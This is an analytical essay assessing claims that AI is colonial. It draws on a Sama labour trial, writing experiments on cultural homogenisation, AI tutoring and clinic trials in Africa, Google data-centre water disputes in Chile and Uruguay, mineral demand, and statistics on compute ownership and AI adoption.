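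Sama was both the subject of the study and a partner in it. It recruited the applicants, taught the course and decided whom to hire. When a large client contract created a sudden need for staff, Sama also required for three months that everyone admitted to the course go into the referral group, which is why that group is so large. This shouldn't bias the main result much, because the analysis adjusts for the month in which people enrolled and the control group continued throughout. Sama had an interest in a good result, but chance still determined which applicants got a referral.

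The trial is good evidence that a strong chance of a job at Sama was better than the applicants' alternatives. This counts against any version of the labour claim in which data work leaves people poorer than they would have been without it. People who had left Sama also seemed to earn more than the control group, which suggests that the experience was useful elsewhere, although the trial did not randomise who left.

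The pay can look generous or meagre depending on the comparison. Atkin and colleagues call it generous, at an average of $301 a month including benefits, or about 2.5 times Kenya's formal minimum wage. Over 22 nine-hour shifts, that comes to about $1.52 an hour, the same as the receptionist's minimum at the time of the OpenAI contract.

The trial has no data on what clients paid Sama, so it can't show who kept most of the value. It also can't show whether later work with violent text harmed people, because the surveys ended before Sama took on the project that TIME investigated.

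### How a job can benefit a worker and still be exploitative

Suppose a boat's engine fails far from shore, and a passing captain offers a tow in exchange for the owner's life savings. The owner accepts and is better off than if the captain had sailed on. Most people would still say the captain took unfair advantage, because the price depends on the owner's desperation and has little to do with the cost of a tow. Philosophers call this mutually beneficial exploitation.

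A deal benefits someone if it leaves her better off than no deal. It exploits her if the other side uses her weak position to leave her with much less than a fair deal would. If a worker could earn $1 an hour elsewhere and her work is worth $5 an hour to a firm after its other costs, any wage between $1 and $5 makes both better off. Researchers running a randomised trial would find a benefit at $1.10 as well as at $4, but they could not learn from the trial which wage is fair.

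People disagree about what makes a wage fair. An economist might choose the wage that employers would offer if they had to compete for the worker. A union might start from the cost of living or an equal split of the gains. Safety matters too, so a job can pay well and still exploit people if the employer hides a serious risk from them.

Defenders of outsourcing reasonably object that nobody accuses a company of exploiting people in Nairobi if it hires no one there and does nothing for them. It seems odd, then, to condemn a company that gave some of them a better job than they had. The usual reply is that hiring people creates duties towards them, just as a doctor may be free to turn a patient away but not to treat one carelessly. This reply works well for safety, since a company can warn people about disturbing material and provide proper care at modest cost. It is less convincing for pay,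 because a company that had to pay much more might hire elsewhere, and the applicants would lose the gain that the trial found.

Researchers would need to know Sama's contract prices and costs, and what workers understood about the material before they agreed to read it, to judge whether the jobs were exploitative. Even then, the trial couldn't show whether any exploitation was colonial, because it didn't examine why the applicants' alternatives were poor.

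### Indian and American writers with the same AI

A model can favour American culture without changing the people who use it. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested whether a model's suggestions change how people write, using 60 Indians and 58 Americans recruited through an online research platform. Each participant wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking the boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans, chosen at random, saw suggestions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they could accept with one key. The others wrote without help.

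With AI, the average time per text fell by 35% for Indians, from 278 to 180 seconds, and by 30% for Americans, from 232 to 161 seconds. The difference between the two reductions could easily be due to chance.

Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the Americans benefited more, because the Indians relied on more suggestions to achieve a similar gain. AI produced 53% of the average Indian text and 42% of the average American one. But the study's measure of benefit divides a writer's overall speed by the number of suggestions accepted. A fast typist who accepts few suggestions scores well even if those suggestions saved no time, so the measure is weak evidence that the AI served Americans better.

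They also report that Indians more often had to change the suggestions they accepted, in 63.5% of tasks compared with 59.4%. The test behind this finding treats 100 random resamples of the same texts as if they were new data. The resamples vary so much that the four-point gap could well be due to chance.

The evidence for a shift in style is better. The researchers used software to turn each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. Texts also became more alike within each country. The researchers then compared texts written with AI in each country with texts written without it in the other. AI moved Indian texts towards unaided American ones by 0.22 standard deviations, and American texts towards unaided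 Indian ones by 0.12. Both shifts are small, but the Indian one is nearly twice as large.

As a second test, they trained a simple program to guess each writer's country. It was right for 90.6% of the texts written without AI and 83.5% of those written with it. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Guessing "Indian" every time would have been right for about 55%. The email task did not include questions about food or festivals, so the writers' style had changed as well as their subject matter. Better grammar doesn't seem to explain the change, since AI reduced errors by similar amounts in both countries.

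Two Indian participants' responses illustrate the lost detail. One, writing without AI, described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali and lighting the house with earthen lamps. The other, writing with AI, described sweets, family gatherings and "happiness and warmth". The AI's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi, and for a festival it was always Christmas. But participants mostly ignored these suggestions. About 14% of Indians with AI wrote about Christmas, compared with 12.5% of those without it.

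The shift in whole texts is real but modest, since the program could still identify the writer's country about five times in six. It is also less certain than the published statistics suggest, because the similarity test treats thousands of pairs of texts as independent when they come from only 118 people, and only 24 Indians wrote without AI.

A recent criticism of the similarity measure is less serious. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, found that some software rates longer texts as more alike regardless of topic. Changes in comment length had produced most of an apparent trend towards uniformity on Reddit after ChatGPT's release. But Liu and Shu rated none of the one-off comparisons that used commercial software as at risk, and the Cornell study was a comparison of this kind. The Cornell texts were also similar in length across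 all four groups.

The experiment supports part of Mollema's argument that chatbots can gradually erase concepts, by showing that people adopt a model's way of putting things even when writing about their own lives. The experiment doesn't show that they come to think differently, because it measured what people wrote in one session with the suggestions in front of them.

### Later writing experiments

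Two experiments published in 2026 built on this work. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) adapted the Cornell design for 73 Indians and 76 Americans. The Indians again relied more on the AI. The study didn't retest whether AI makes Indian writing more American, because every participant had AI suggestions. Its new finding is that people used about 20% less AI text after seeing a chart of values that the researchers attributed to the model.

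The other experiment compared employees in two rich countries. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Japanese and 89 American employees to write three difficult emails to a supervisor in their own languages: one alone, one with a direct AI draft and one with an indirect, apologetic AI draft. The researchers counted markers of indirectness and deference, such as apologies and polite requests. With the direct draft, Japanese writers used 3.7 fewer markers per 100 words than when they wrote alone. With the apologetic draft, Americans used 4.9 more. Drafts closer to the writers' usual style had little effect.

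Sakai and colleagues infer that a culturally foreign draft has more influence than a familiar one. A simpler explanation is that people kept around 90% of whatever draft they received, so a draft far from their own style was bound to move them further. The sizes of the shifts are also unusual, because the researchers chose the drafts that differed most in style. They excluded people who had not asked for both drafts, which left nearly all the Japanese participants but only 64% of the Americans.

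The result still matters for the colonial claim because the influence worked in both directions and the United States never colonised Japan. Accepting a ready-made draft seems to be an ordinary human habit. There could be something colonial in whose style the draft has to begin with, but that style isn't fixed. When Sakai and colleagues wrote their prompts in Japanese, all three models they used produced more deferential drafts than in English.

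*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a locally built model would avoid Westernising its users' writing. In the study, 115 Indian users wrote with suggestions from an Indian model and a global one, and both led to Westernised or exoticised writing. The researchers blame a shortage of Indian cultural material, especially in the first stage of training. Some Indian models are also adapted versions of global ones. A country can therefore reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers and still have the cultural problem.

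### Tutoring, business advice and clinical help

Kwet argued that technology companies enter African schools to win lifelong customers. If AI services mainly benefit their suppliers, trials should find that users gain little. The results so far are mixed, and some are impressive.

In mid-2024 about 800 students in their first year of senior secondary school took part in after-school English classes in Edo State, Nigeria (Vota 2025). Teachers led them through exercises with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, by De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, compared them with students randomly assigned not to attend. After six weeks the students with the AI tutor scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI.

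The effect on English alone was 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th to about the 59th percentile. This is a fairer measure than the overall gain, because the other students had less reason to know about AI. Students of all abilities gained, but girls and students who were already doing well gained more. De Simone and colleagues equate the overall gain with one and a half to two years of ordinary schooling, a figure that is high in large part because students normally learn little in a year.

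The students also had extra lessons with a teacher, so the trial can't show how much the AI itself contributed. That would require a comparison group with the same number of after-school lessons but no AI. The World Bank ran the trial, which makes the result more credible than if Microsoft had run it. Nigerian teachers led the lessons, which followed the Nigerian curriculum, but Microsoft may still have gained future customers.

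A trial of AI business advice in Kenya had less even results. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave randomly chosen small-business owners access to a GPT-4 adviser through WhatsApp. They found no clear average effect on revenue and profit. Owners who had been doing well at the start gained just over 15%, but those who had been doing badly, and could least afford a loss, ended up about 8% worse off. Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, and the difference in results came from which suggestions they chose and how they carried them out. The loss is hard to call extraction, because no supplier took the money, but a company that charged for such a service would earn as much from the owners it harmed as from those it helped.

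Of these experiments, the one on clinical help involved a supplier most closely. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, used an OpenAI model to build a tool that checks clinicians' notes during a visit and warns them of possible mistakes. Penda and OpenAI studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics and reported in 2025 that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients' own reports of their recovery showed no clear difference. OpenAI had a commercial interest in the result, so a trial by an independent group would carry more weight. But a Kenyan company designed the service for its own clinics, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that foreign products are forced on passive users.

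These trials make it hard to argue that AI services in Africa bring their users nothing. They don't show who benefits most, because none of them measured what the supplier gained in revenue, data or future customers. A large benefit can also increase dependence, since a clinic that relies on a good chatbot has a strong reason to accept a higher price. Researchers could measure this dependence by offering some clinics an open-weight alternative and recording how much accuracy they lose and how much it costs them to switch.

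## Case studies of water and minerals

None of these trials counted the water and metals used to provide the AI services. Hao's *Empire of AI* discusses both in a chapter that presents data centres in South America as a continuation of colonial plunder. One of its main examples is a $200 million data centre that Google planned in Cerrillos, a suburb of Santiago, Chile. The book's key figure for Cerrillos was about a thousand times too high, so the case also shows why such figures need checking.

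### The Cerrillos figure

In 2019 Google applied for environmental approval and stated that the cooling system could draw up to 169 litres of water a second. Over a year that makes:

169 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 = 5,329,584,000 litres

Hao divided this by 5,097,946 litres, the amount households in Cerrillos used in 2019 according to a municipal water service document. The result was 1,045, and Hao wrote in the book that the data centre could use "more than one thousand times" the water consumed by the suburb's 88,000 residents.

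Dividing the household figure by the number of residents exposes the error:

5,097,946 ÷ 88,000 ÷ 365 ≈ 0.16 litres per person per day

That is less than a glass of water for drinking, cooking and washing. The blogger Andy Masley made this check in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* (Masley, 2025), and guessed that someone had mistaken cubic metres for litres. Hao replied that the figure had looked strange to her too. Her collaborator, a Chilean journalist, had asked the water service about the units but got no answer, and other journalists and organisations in Chile had vouched for the number.

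Masley was right. When Hao (2025) corrected the book that December, she explained that the water service had labelled figures in cubic metres as "litros" (litres). A cubic metre is 1,000 litres, so households had used 5,097,946,720 litres, or about 159 litres per person per day, close to the Chilean average of 180. This lowers the ratio to 1.045, and the book now says that the data centre could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos.

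AFP's *Drought forces Big Tech to rethink thirsty LatAm data centres*, published in the Oman Observer in autumn 2024, got the scale right before the book came out. It compared the plan's water use with the suburb's annual consumption, and put that use at seven billion litres a year, which is more than 169 litres a second would produce. AFP may have used Google's total water rights in Cerrillos, which Gadget Review's *Chile's AI Data Centers Are Draining Ancient Wetlands Dry* gives as 228 litres a second. Semafor's *Chile Google data center gets permit partially revoked* gave 7.6 million litres a day, which is about half of what 169 litres a second comes to and the same as the figure for a Google project in Uruguay.

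### What to compare the water with

Masley praised Hao for the correction, but they still disagree about using the maximum figure. He argues that companies request enough water for the hottest days with every server running, and then use much less. Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, had about the same limit and used a fifth of it. He therefore expects that the Cerrillos centre would have used about a million gallons a day. He calculates that this is 3% of the 54.1 billion litres a year sold by the whole municipal water system, which serves about 650,000 people.

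He also makes a smaller error in converting a million gallons a day to 1.77 billion litres a year. The correct figure is about 1.4 billion, which makes the share 2.6%.

Hao kept the maximum because the data centre was only a proposal and researchers do not agree on how much to subtract. A company can also ask for more water later. SourceMaterial's *Big Tech's data centre push will take water* (2025) confirms that Amazon requested 48% more for three existing data centres in Aragon, Spain. But Google told SourceMaterial for the same investigation that it would not use its full permit in Mesa, Arizona, which is an example in Masley's favour.

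Google's existing data centre in Quilicura, another suburb of Santiago, is a closer guide than Oregon or Spain. Google says the centre consumed about 461 million litres of water in 2024, according to GDA's *¿Qué tanta agua usan los data centers hoy en Chile?*, an article from the newspaper El Mercurio. Gadget Review, a consumer technology site and not the strongest source, reports that Google's water rights there allow 50 litres a second, or 1.58 billion litres a year. On those figures, the centre consumed 29% of its allowance.

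| Assumption about Cerrillos | Litres a year | Compared with household use in Cerrillos | Compared with the municipal system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full 169 litres a second | 5.33 billion | 105% | 9.8% |
| Same share of the limit as in Quilicura | 1.56 billion | 31% | 2.9% |
| Masley's million gallons a day | 1.38 billion | 27% | 2.6% |

Hao's phrase "could use" is fair if readers know that the figure is an upper limit. The full amount is probably three to five times too high as a forecast.

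Google planned to pump the water from three wells on the site under its own water rights, as Santiago's environmental court recorded in its ruling, the Segundo Tribunal Ambiental's *Sentencia R 271 2020* (2024). Neither comparison is quite right, because the water would not have come from the mains. Hao's book was wrong that the company would take it directly from the public supply, and Masley was wrong that it would raise demand on the municipal system.

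The wells could still have affected other people, because the aquifer beneath them supplies much of Santiago's population. Their water use is best compared with what the aquifer could spare, which seems to have been nothing. By mid-2010, rights holders could already claim more water than the aquifer could sustain, and in 2019 the government stopped granting new rights.

Google had acquired existing water rights and moved them from elsewhere in the aquifer, rather than asking for new ones. If the previous owners had been pumping the full amount, the data centre would not have increased the total withdrawn, but nobody had measured how much they were pumping.

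### Withdrawal and consumption

Hao's other correction concerns AI's water use worldwide. The book had said that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027, citing researchers at the University of California, Riverside. That figure (4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres) was their estimate of withdrawal, which is all the water taken from rivers, lakes and aquifers. Consumption is the part that does not go back, mostly because it evaporates. The researchers projected consumption of 0.38 to 0.60 billion cubic metres, about 9% of withdrawal.

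The gap is so wide because the estimate includes the power stations that supply the data centres. A power station beside a river may draw in a lot of water to cool its steam and return most of it, somewhat warmer. Masley calculates that drinking water used inside the data centres would be about 3% of the total in the book. The corrected passage refers to water "use" and states that the water is mostly fresh and that some of it goes into generating electricity.

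For a town worried about running out of water, consumption is usually the better measure. Withdrawal also matters, for instance where a river is too low for a power station to run. The distinction would have made little difference in Cerrillos, because Google held "consumptive" rights, which do not require the holder to return any water, and cooling towers work by evaporation.

### How residents stopped the first design

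MOSACAT, a local community movement for water and territory, read Google's 347-page filing and found the figure of 169 litres. In August 2019 the authorities rejected a request for public participation because it arrived too late.

The national water authority also had doubts, objecting on 31 January 2020 that Google had not ruled out serious harm from a predicted 60-centimetre fall in the water level. When the environmental regulator asked it to clarify, the authority replied on 7 February that the project seemed to have no effect on water, because the previous owners of the water rights had never paid the fee for unused rights and so had presumably been pumping. It admitted that it had no field data to confirm this. The regional commission approved the project later that month.

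The municipality and 14 residents went to court. In February 2022, Google proposed replacing the water-based cooling towers with air cooling. The municipality and 13 of the residents then withdrew, according to Climate Case Chart's *Municipality of Cerrillos (Google Data Center) v. Evaluation Commission*. Only Claudia Fuentes Lizama continued, and Google's side argued that she had no standing, partly because she had moved to another municipality.

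She won on the main point in February 2024, when the Segundo Tribunal Ambiental partly annulled the permit and suspended the rest. The judges called the water authority's statements contradictory and hypothetical, and ordered a new assessment of the aquifer that would account for climate change. That September, Google gave up the original design and said it would start again with air cooling.

The campaign and the lawsuit had evidently influenced the design before the judges ruled. FIMA, a Chilean environmental organisation, told El Mercurio that the industry had reacted to warnings from communities. Air cooling uses less water but generally needs more electricity, and Google defends water cooling elsewhere as more energy-efficient. If the extra electricity comes from a power station that evaporates water, some of the water consumption just moves there. That share may be small in Chile, which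 has abundant solar power.

### Uruguay's secret figure

Google also planned a data centre near Montevideo, Uruguay. Daniel Pena, a sociology researcher, found the proposal on the environment ministry's website with the water figures marked as confidential. He asked for them, and the ministry refused because they were proprietary. Pena sued, relying on a constitutional clause about water, and won in March 2023.

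The ministry then revealed that Google planned to take two million gallons a day from the drinking water supply, equal to the daily use of 55,000 people. Unlike the Chilean comparison, this one is plausible, since it implies that each person uses about 138 litres a day.

It is also about 1.5% of Montevideo's supply. Masley arrives at 0.3% by assuming, from the example of Oregon, that Google would have used only a fifth of the planned amount. Even 1.5% is small compared with farming's use. Hao writes that more than 80% of Uruguay's fresh water goes to industry, mostly to crops such as rice and soybeans, and Masley replies that most countries divide their water similarly.

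Soon after the ruling, a record drought left much of Montevideo with salty tap water. Google had not yet built the data centre, so it did not cause this. But people who could not drink their tap water had good reason to ask why their government had kept secret how much water a large new user would need. Thousands protested against Google and other industries. The company later switched to air cooling and, by Hao's account, cut the project to a third of its size.

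### Quilicura's dry wetland

Quilicura is a better test of actual harm, because Google's data centre there has been using water for years. In May 2026 The Guardian reported on the suburb's drying wetland. The headline, reproduced in Blue Community's *Wetland but no Water*, referred to "how the datacentre boom is exacerbating Chile's mega-drought". Rodrigo Vallejos, a law student, had noticed five years earlier that the 468-hectare wetland was drying up.

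Data centres can worsen water shortages during a drought, but they do not cause the drought and are not the only users of water. Research that the court cited in the Cerrillos case attributes the decline of groundwater in central Chile to both drier conditions and overexploitation.

Google used 461 million litres of water in 2024, about as much as 8,000 people in Cerrillos use at home. The company says a golf course uses more. Spread over the wetland, the water would form a layer about ten centimetres deep, which sounds more serious. None of these comparisons shows how much of the drying Google caused. To estimate that, hydrologists would have to model the groundwater with and without the company's wells, then do the same for the drought and the other wells in the area. They would also need metered data, because AFP's earlier figure of about a billion litres a year would roughly double Google's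 share.

Future data centres may have less effect on Chile's water than existing ones. Belaich (2026), in *Google cambia agua por aire para enfriar centro de datos en Chile*, counts 36 in operation and 34 planned, mostly on the outskirts of Santiago. The industry's association told El Mercurio that no data centre installed in the past five years consumes water permanently, because they recirculate it or cool with gas. Microsoft says that it uses no water for cooling in Chile. Both are interested parties, but FIMA has seen the same trend in the projects under environmental assessment. The trend is hard to reconcile with a projection in Gadget Review that Chilean data centres will use 31.8 billion litres a year by 2030, about 70 times what Google reported for Quilicura.

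### Lithium, copper and cobalt

Servers, cables, power lines and backup batteries contain copper, lithium and other metals. In *Critiques of Data Colonialism*, a chapter of *Dialogues in Data Power* (Jarke and Bates, 2024), Benedetta Brevini writes that demand for minerals "driven by the adoption of AI" will raise the European Union's lithium demand by 3,500% by 2050. She adds that many mines in the Global South are on Indigenous land, and that mining companies often displace people without their consent or proper compensation.

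Brevini cites the European Commission for the percentage. The only matching entry in the chapter's references is a page about Eurodac, a database of asylum seekers' fingerprints, which another contributor cites in an argument about borders. The number probably comes from a study by the Belgian university KU Leuven, which projected that Europe would need 35 times more lithium by 2050. en-former gives the amounts as 23,000 tonnes a year now and 861,000 in 2050.

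That study is about climate policy. According to *Europe's Green Deal requires massive amounts of battery metals*, it estimates the metals Europe needs for electric cars, batteries, wind and solar power, hydrogen and electricity grids to become climate-neutral. It also projects 330% more cobalt and 35% more copper. Eurometaux's *Study quantifies metal supplies needed to reach EU's climate neutrality goal* states that Europe's metal producers commissioned the work. They therefore had an interest in high figures. But *EU adds lithium to critical raw materials list* reports an even higher earlier estimate of about 60 times more lithium by 2050, again for car batteries and energy storage.

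We can therefore learn almost nothing about AI from the 3,500% figure. Some of the new solar farms and power lines will serve data centres, but the projected growth in lithium comes mostly from replacing petrol and coal, and most of it would remain if nobody built any more AI systems.

To work out AI's real share of demand for a metal, an analyst would multiply the tonnes in a typical data centre and its equipment by the number of data centres built in a year, then by the fraction of their capacity that runs AI, and divide by annual world demand. The result for copper would depend heavily on whether a new power line to a data centre counts towards AI's use or the grid's. The share would also differ between metals, since a data centre needs cables and transformers however it stores its backup power.

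A mine can seriously damage the area around it no matter who buys the metal. But if most of its lithium goes into cars, carmakers and the governments that promote electric cars bear more responsibility for the damage than AI companies do, and pressure on AI companies will do little to help the people who live nearby.

### Who decides

The corrected ratio does not show whether people in Cerrillos had a fair say. Masley suggests that a country with a data centre may be trading some water for more taxable industry. That is a reasonable description if people know what they are giving up and can refuse. Uruguay's government kept the amount of water secret until a court ordered its release. In Chile the regulator rejected the residents' request to take part, though one of them later stopped the project in court.

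That victory may not last, because Google's subsidiary revived the Cerrillos project in June 2026, and this time the project may not need an environmental assessment. Roa Núñez (2026), in *Solicitan a CIDH pedir explicaciones a Chile por cambiar regulaciones*, explains that data centres used to need an assessment if they stored more than 80 tonnes of diesel for their backup generators. A decree published in January 2026 raised the limit to 1,000 tonnes and also exempted high-voltage lines of up to two kilometres. Google now only has to ask the regulator to confirm that the project is exempt, and residents have no part in that procedure.

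MOSACAT and other groups complained to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights in August. They pointed out that the decree left the limits for producing fuel unchanged but multiplied the limits for storing it, which is all that data centres do, by 12 to 83. In November they told a regional council committee that the project would bring noise, heat and a risk of diesel leaking into the aquifer, according to El Ciudadano's *Organizaciones denunciaron impactos que tendría data center de Google en Cerrillos* (2026). The switch to air cooling has removed most of the original complaint about water, but an assessment would normally examine these other matters.

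MOSACAT's Tania Rodríguez describes "a state apparatus completely subordinated to corporate interests" in an interview with Rüsberg (2026). The decree is good evidence that the Chilean government made things easier for data centres, but weaker evidence of neocolonialism in Nkrumah's sense, which would require Google or the United States to have steered the decision. Global Voices' *The human cost of the data center push in Latin America* (2026) describes an investigation which found that technology executives held thousands of meetings with officials around the world between 2012 and 2025, often about data centres and regulation. Minutes of the meetings in Chile, or drafts of the decree showing a company's changes, would be much better evidence than the number of meetings.

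The Chilean government could also have written the decree without any pressure, because it wanted the investment. Rich countries make similar choices. In Aragon, in Spain, opponents accused Amazon of rushing its request for more water through over Christmas, and the regional government called the effect of new data centres on the region's water "imperceptible".

The amount of water used matters for the aquifer, but much less for the charge of colonialism. The people of Cerrillos would have no colonial complaint if they had freely agreed to sell Google as much water as they use themselves, but they could have one over a much smaller amount if an outside power had overruled them.

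## Statistics on ownership, use and public opinion

A government can more easily refuse a foreign company if it can turn to another supplier. Figures on chips, data centres and users help show how many countries have that option, so they are directly relevant to the claim that countries become dependent. They cannot show that a supplier has used its position to change a government's policy.

### Who owns the chips and where they are

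Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone had about a quarter. Chinese companies together had just over 5%.

The research group Epoch AI uses chip sales, company accounts and analysts' reports to estimate who owns AI chips. Its *AI Chip Owners* explains that the figures assign chips to their owners, not their users, so chips that OpenAI rents from Microsoft count as Microsoft's. The figures leave out chips smuggled into China, which Epoch thinks are too few to affect the results much. They also don't show who owns the companies, and Slobodian points out that many ordinary savers hold shares in them.

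AI data centre capacity is also concentrated in a few countries. For *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026), Xie, Bistline and colleagues compiled a list of 9,946 data centres and identified those that seem to be built for AI. The United States had 67% of the capacity at these AI sites in 2024, the top three countries had 81% and the top ten had 93%. Direct public evidence of AI use was available for only 181 sites, so the researchers inferred whether the others were used for AI from features such as power supply and liquid cooling. Countries that publish little about their data centres, such as China, may therefore have more AI capacity than the list suggests.

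*Compute North vs. Compute South*, by the Oxford researchers Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, sorts countries by the chips that large cloud companies offer there. The "Compute North" has chips powerful enough to train advanced models, the "Compute South" has chips better suited to running them, and the "Compute Desert" has neither. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that in the researchers' 2025 update, 33 countries had AI data centres and 24 of those could train models. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* gives 32 countries with AI data centres and more than 150 with virtually nothing.

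These counts cover only public cloud services, so a country with a university supercomputer can still be classed as a compute desert. *The geography of AI compute* points out that such maps also record whether chips are available in a place, but not how many. A country with a few hundred chips can look the same as one with a hundred thousand.

Africa has over 140 data centres of all kinds, according to *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026). South Africa has 64, Nigeria 28 and Kenya 19. African companies and researchers have mostly rented computing power in Europe or the United States, and unreliable electricity discourages suppliers from building closer to them.

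Computing power is easy to trade across borders, so renting it from abroad is not a problem in itself. The World Bank's *Compute*, a chapter of its 2025 report on digital progress, estimates that the United States accounts for 87% of the world's cloud exports, and also shows who buys them.

| Countries by income | Share of rented data centre space, June 2025 | Share of US cloud exports, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
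| High | 77% | 84% |
| Upper-middle | 18% | 14% |
| Lower-middle | 5% | 2% |
| Low | Under 0.1% | About 0% |

This sales pattern is unusual for an empire. Colonial powers forced their manufactured goods on the colonies, but American cloud companies sell mostly to other rich countries and hardly anything to the poorest. Adams's worry about countries being left behind fits the table better than Kwet's account of captured markets. Kwet could answer that sales are a poor measure of dependence, because a small country might spend very little and still keep its only tax register on an American server.

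The United States also depends on others. A single manufacturer in Taiwan makes the chips that provide almost all the computing power behind leading models (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*, 2026). Unlike Malawi, however, the United States has a great deal to offer in return.

### Foreign control of a local data centre

Suppose a Kenyan ministry keeps its records in a data centre outside Nairobi that an American company runs. Kenya has authority over the site because it is on Kenyan soil. But international law also lets a state regulate its own nationals abroad, including companies, so the United States can order the operator to hand over the records. Whether the order succeeds depends on the company's cooperation, treaties and whether the operator can read the data.

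For *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), Richardson, Yi and colleagues collected public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects, worth $360 billion, in 123 countries outside the United States, and recorded each operator's nationality.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese, including in China | 8% | 5% |
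| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 1% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% |

Among projects with a known operator, American companies account for about three-quarters of the investment. If every unidentified operator were domestic, domestic companies would account for 47%, about the same as American companies. The actual split is probably between these two cases. Data collection ended in 2024, before much of the recent building boom, and public sources contain little information about projects in China.

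In response to governments' worries about this, technology companies now sell "sovereign" clouds, models and data centres. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* reviews the products of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. These products give customers more control over where data is stored and how a model runs, but they often change the form of dependence without reducing it. For example, a government that builds on Nvidia's system would find it expensive to move to another chipmaker, and OpenAI's offer brings its best models closer to the customer without giving the customer control of the underlying system, as CIO Dive reports.

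*Sovereignty Myth-Making in the AI Race*, a critical article in Tech Policy Press, argues that buyers of such products give up part of the sovereignty they think they are buying. This is sometimes true, but a country can buy from abroad and keep control. Most countries import their aircraft and still decide who may use their airspace. Control depends on whether the country could keep the service running if the seller left.

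### Who uses generative AI

Microsoft (2026) estimated that 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026. In the second quarter the figures were 28.8% and 16.2%, with a world average of 18.8%, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). Microsoft describes the gap as widening, and it grew from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points. But the North's rate was about 1.8 times the South's in both quarters, so the two rates grew by nearly the same proportion.

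Despite the gap, the same averages imply that about two-thirds of all users live in the South, because they are consistent only if about a fifth of the world's working-age people live in the North.

A country's colonial history is a poor predictor of how widely its people use generative AI. The United Arab Emirates, a British protectorate until 1971, and Singapore, a former British colony, have the highest rates of use. In Singapore, 64.3% of working-age people use generative AI, compared with 33.0% in the United States. In Thailand, which was never a colony, the figure is 13.4%, according to RYT9's *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง UAE-สิงคโปร์นำ* (2026).

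Language, as well as income, seems to affect AI use. In Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, countries where most people speak a language with little text online, such as Malawi and Laos, had lower use even after adjusting for income and internet access. This supports the complaint that models serve some languages badly, but it is only a correlation, and these countries may differ in other ways, such as schooling.

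Anthropic compares use of its chatbot, Claude, across countries by dividing each country's share of total use by its share of the world's working-age people, so a country with average use per working-age person scores 1. In Anthropic's *Economic Index* from September 2025, Singapore scored 4.6, Indonesia 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. High-income countries averaged about 2, roughly four times the average for middle-income countries, according to the World Bank's *From predictions to practice*.

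Anthropic found that countries with 1% higher income per person tend to use Claude 0.7% more per person. At that rate, a country with ten times the income per person would use Claude about five times as much per person (10^0.7 ≈ 5). According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Ranks Among Top Claude Users But Anthropic Flags Widening AI Divide*, a later Anthropic report found "no evidence that low use countries are catching up" or that the leaders were pulling further ahead.

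Rich countries use Claude far more than poor ones. But Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, reanalysed Anthropic's data and found that the relationship between income and use does not hold among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. Something else must account for most of the differences between those countries. Language, prices and government policy are all plausible explanations.

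Company data has other limits. Microsoft gets its data mostly from devices and services that report to it and adjusts for people who use others, so its estimates are least certain where people use cheap Android phones or Chinese apps. Anthropic counts only the use of Claude, which is popular with programmers and not officially available in China. Both companies also have a commercial reason to present low use as a problem that more AI would solve.

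None of these figures directly measures dependence. A country where one person in ten uses a chatbot could stop using it immediately, though this would make things harder for some people, especially students, since Anthropic (2026) reports that the share of use for coursework is highest in the poorest countries. A more direct measure of dependence would be the share of hospitals, banks and ministries that could not work for a week without a particular foreign supplier.

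### Chinese and national models as a way out

A supplier's power over a government depends on what the government would lose by leaving:

cost of leaving = value of the current service − value of the best alternative + cost of switching

A company that threatens to withdraw can demand concessions up to roughly this cost. A good open-weight model lowers it by improving the alternative.

The best open-weight models are Chinese. On tests of cyber skills, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai performs about as well as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. That lag matters little to a ministry that wants to translate forms or answer questions about pensions, but it may be too long for an agency that has to stop hackers who use the newest models.

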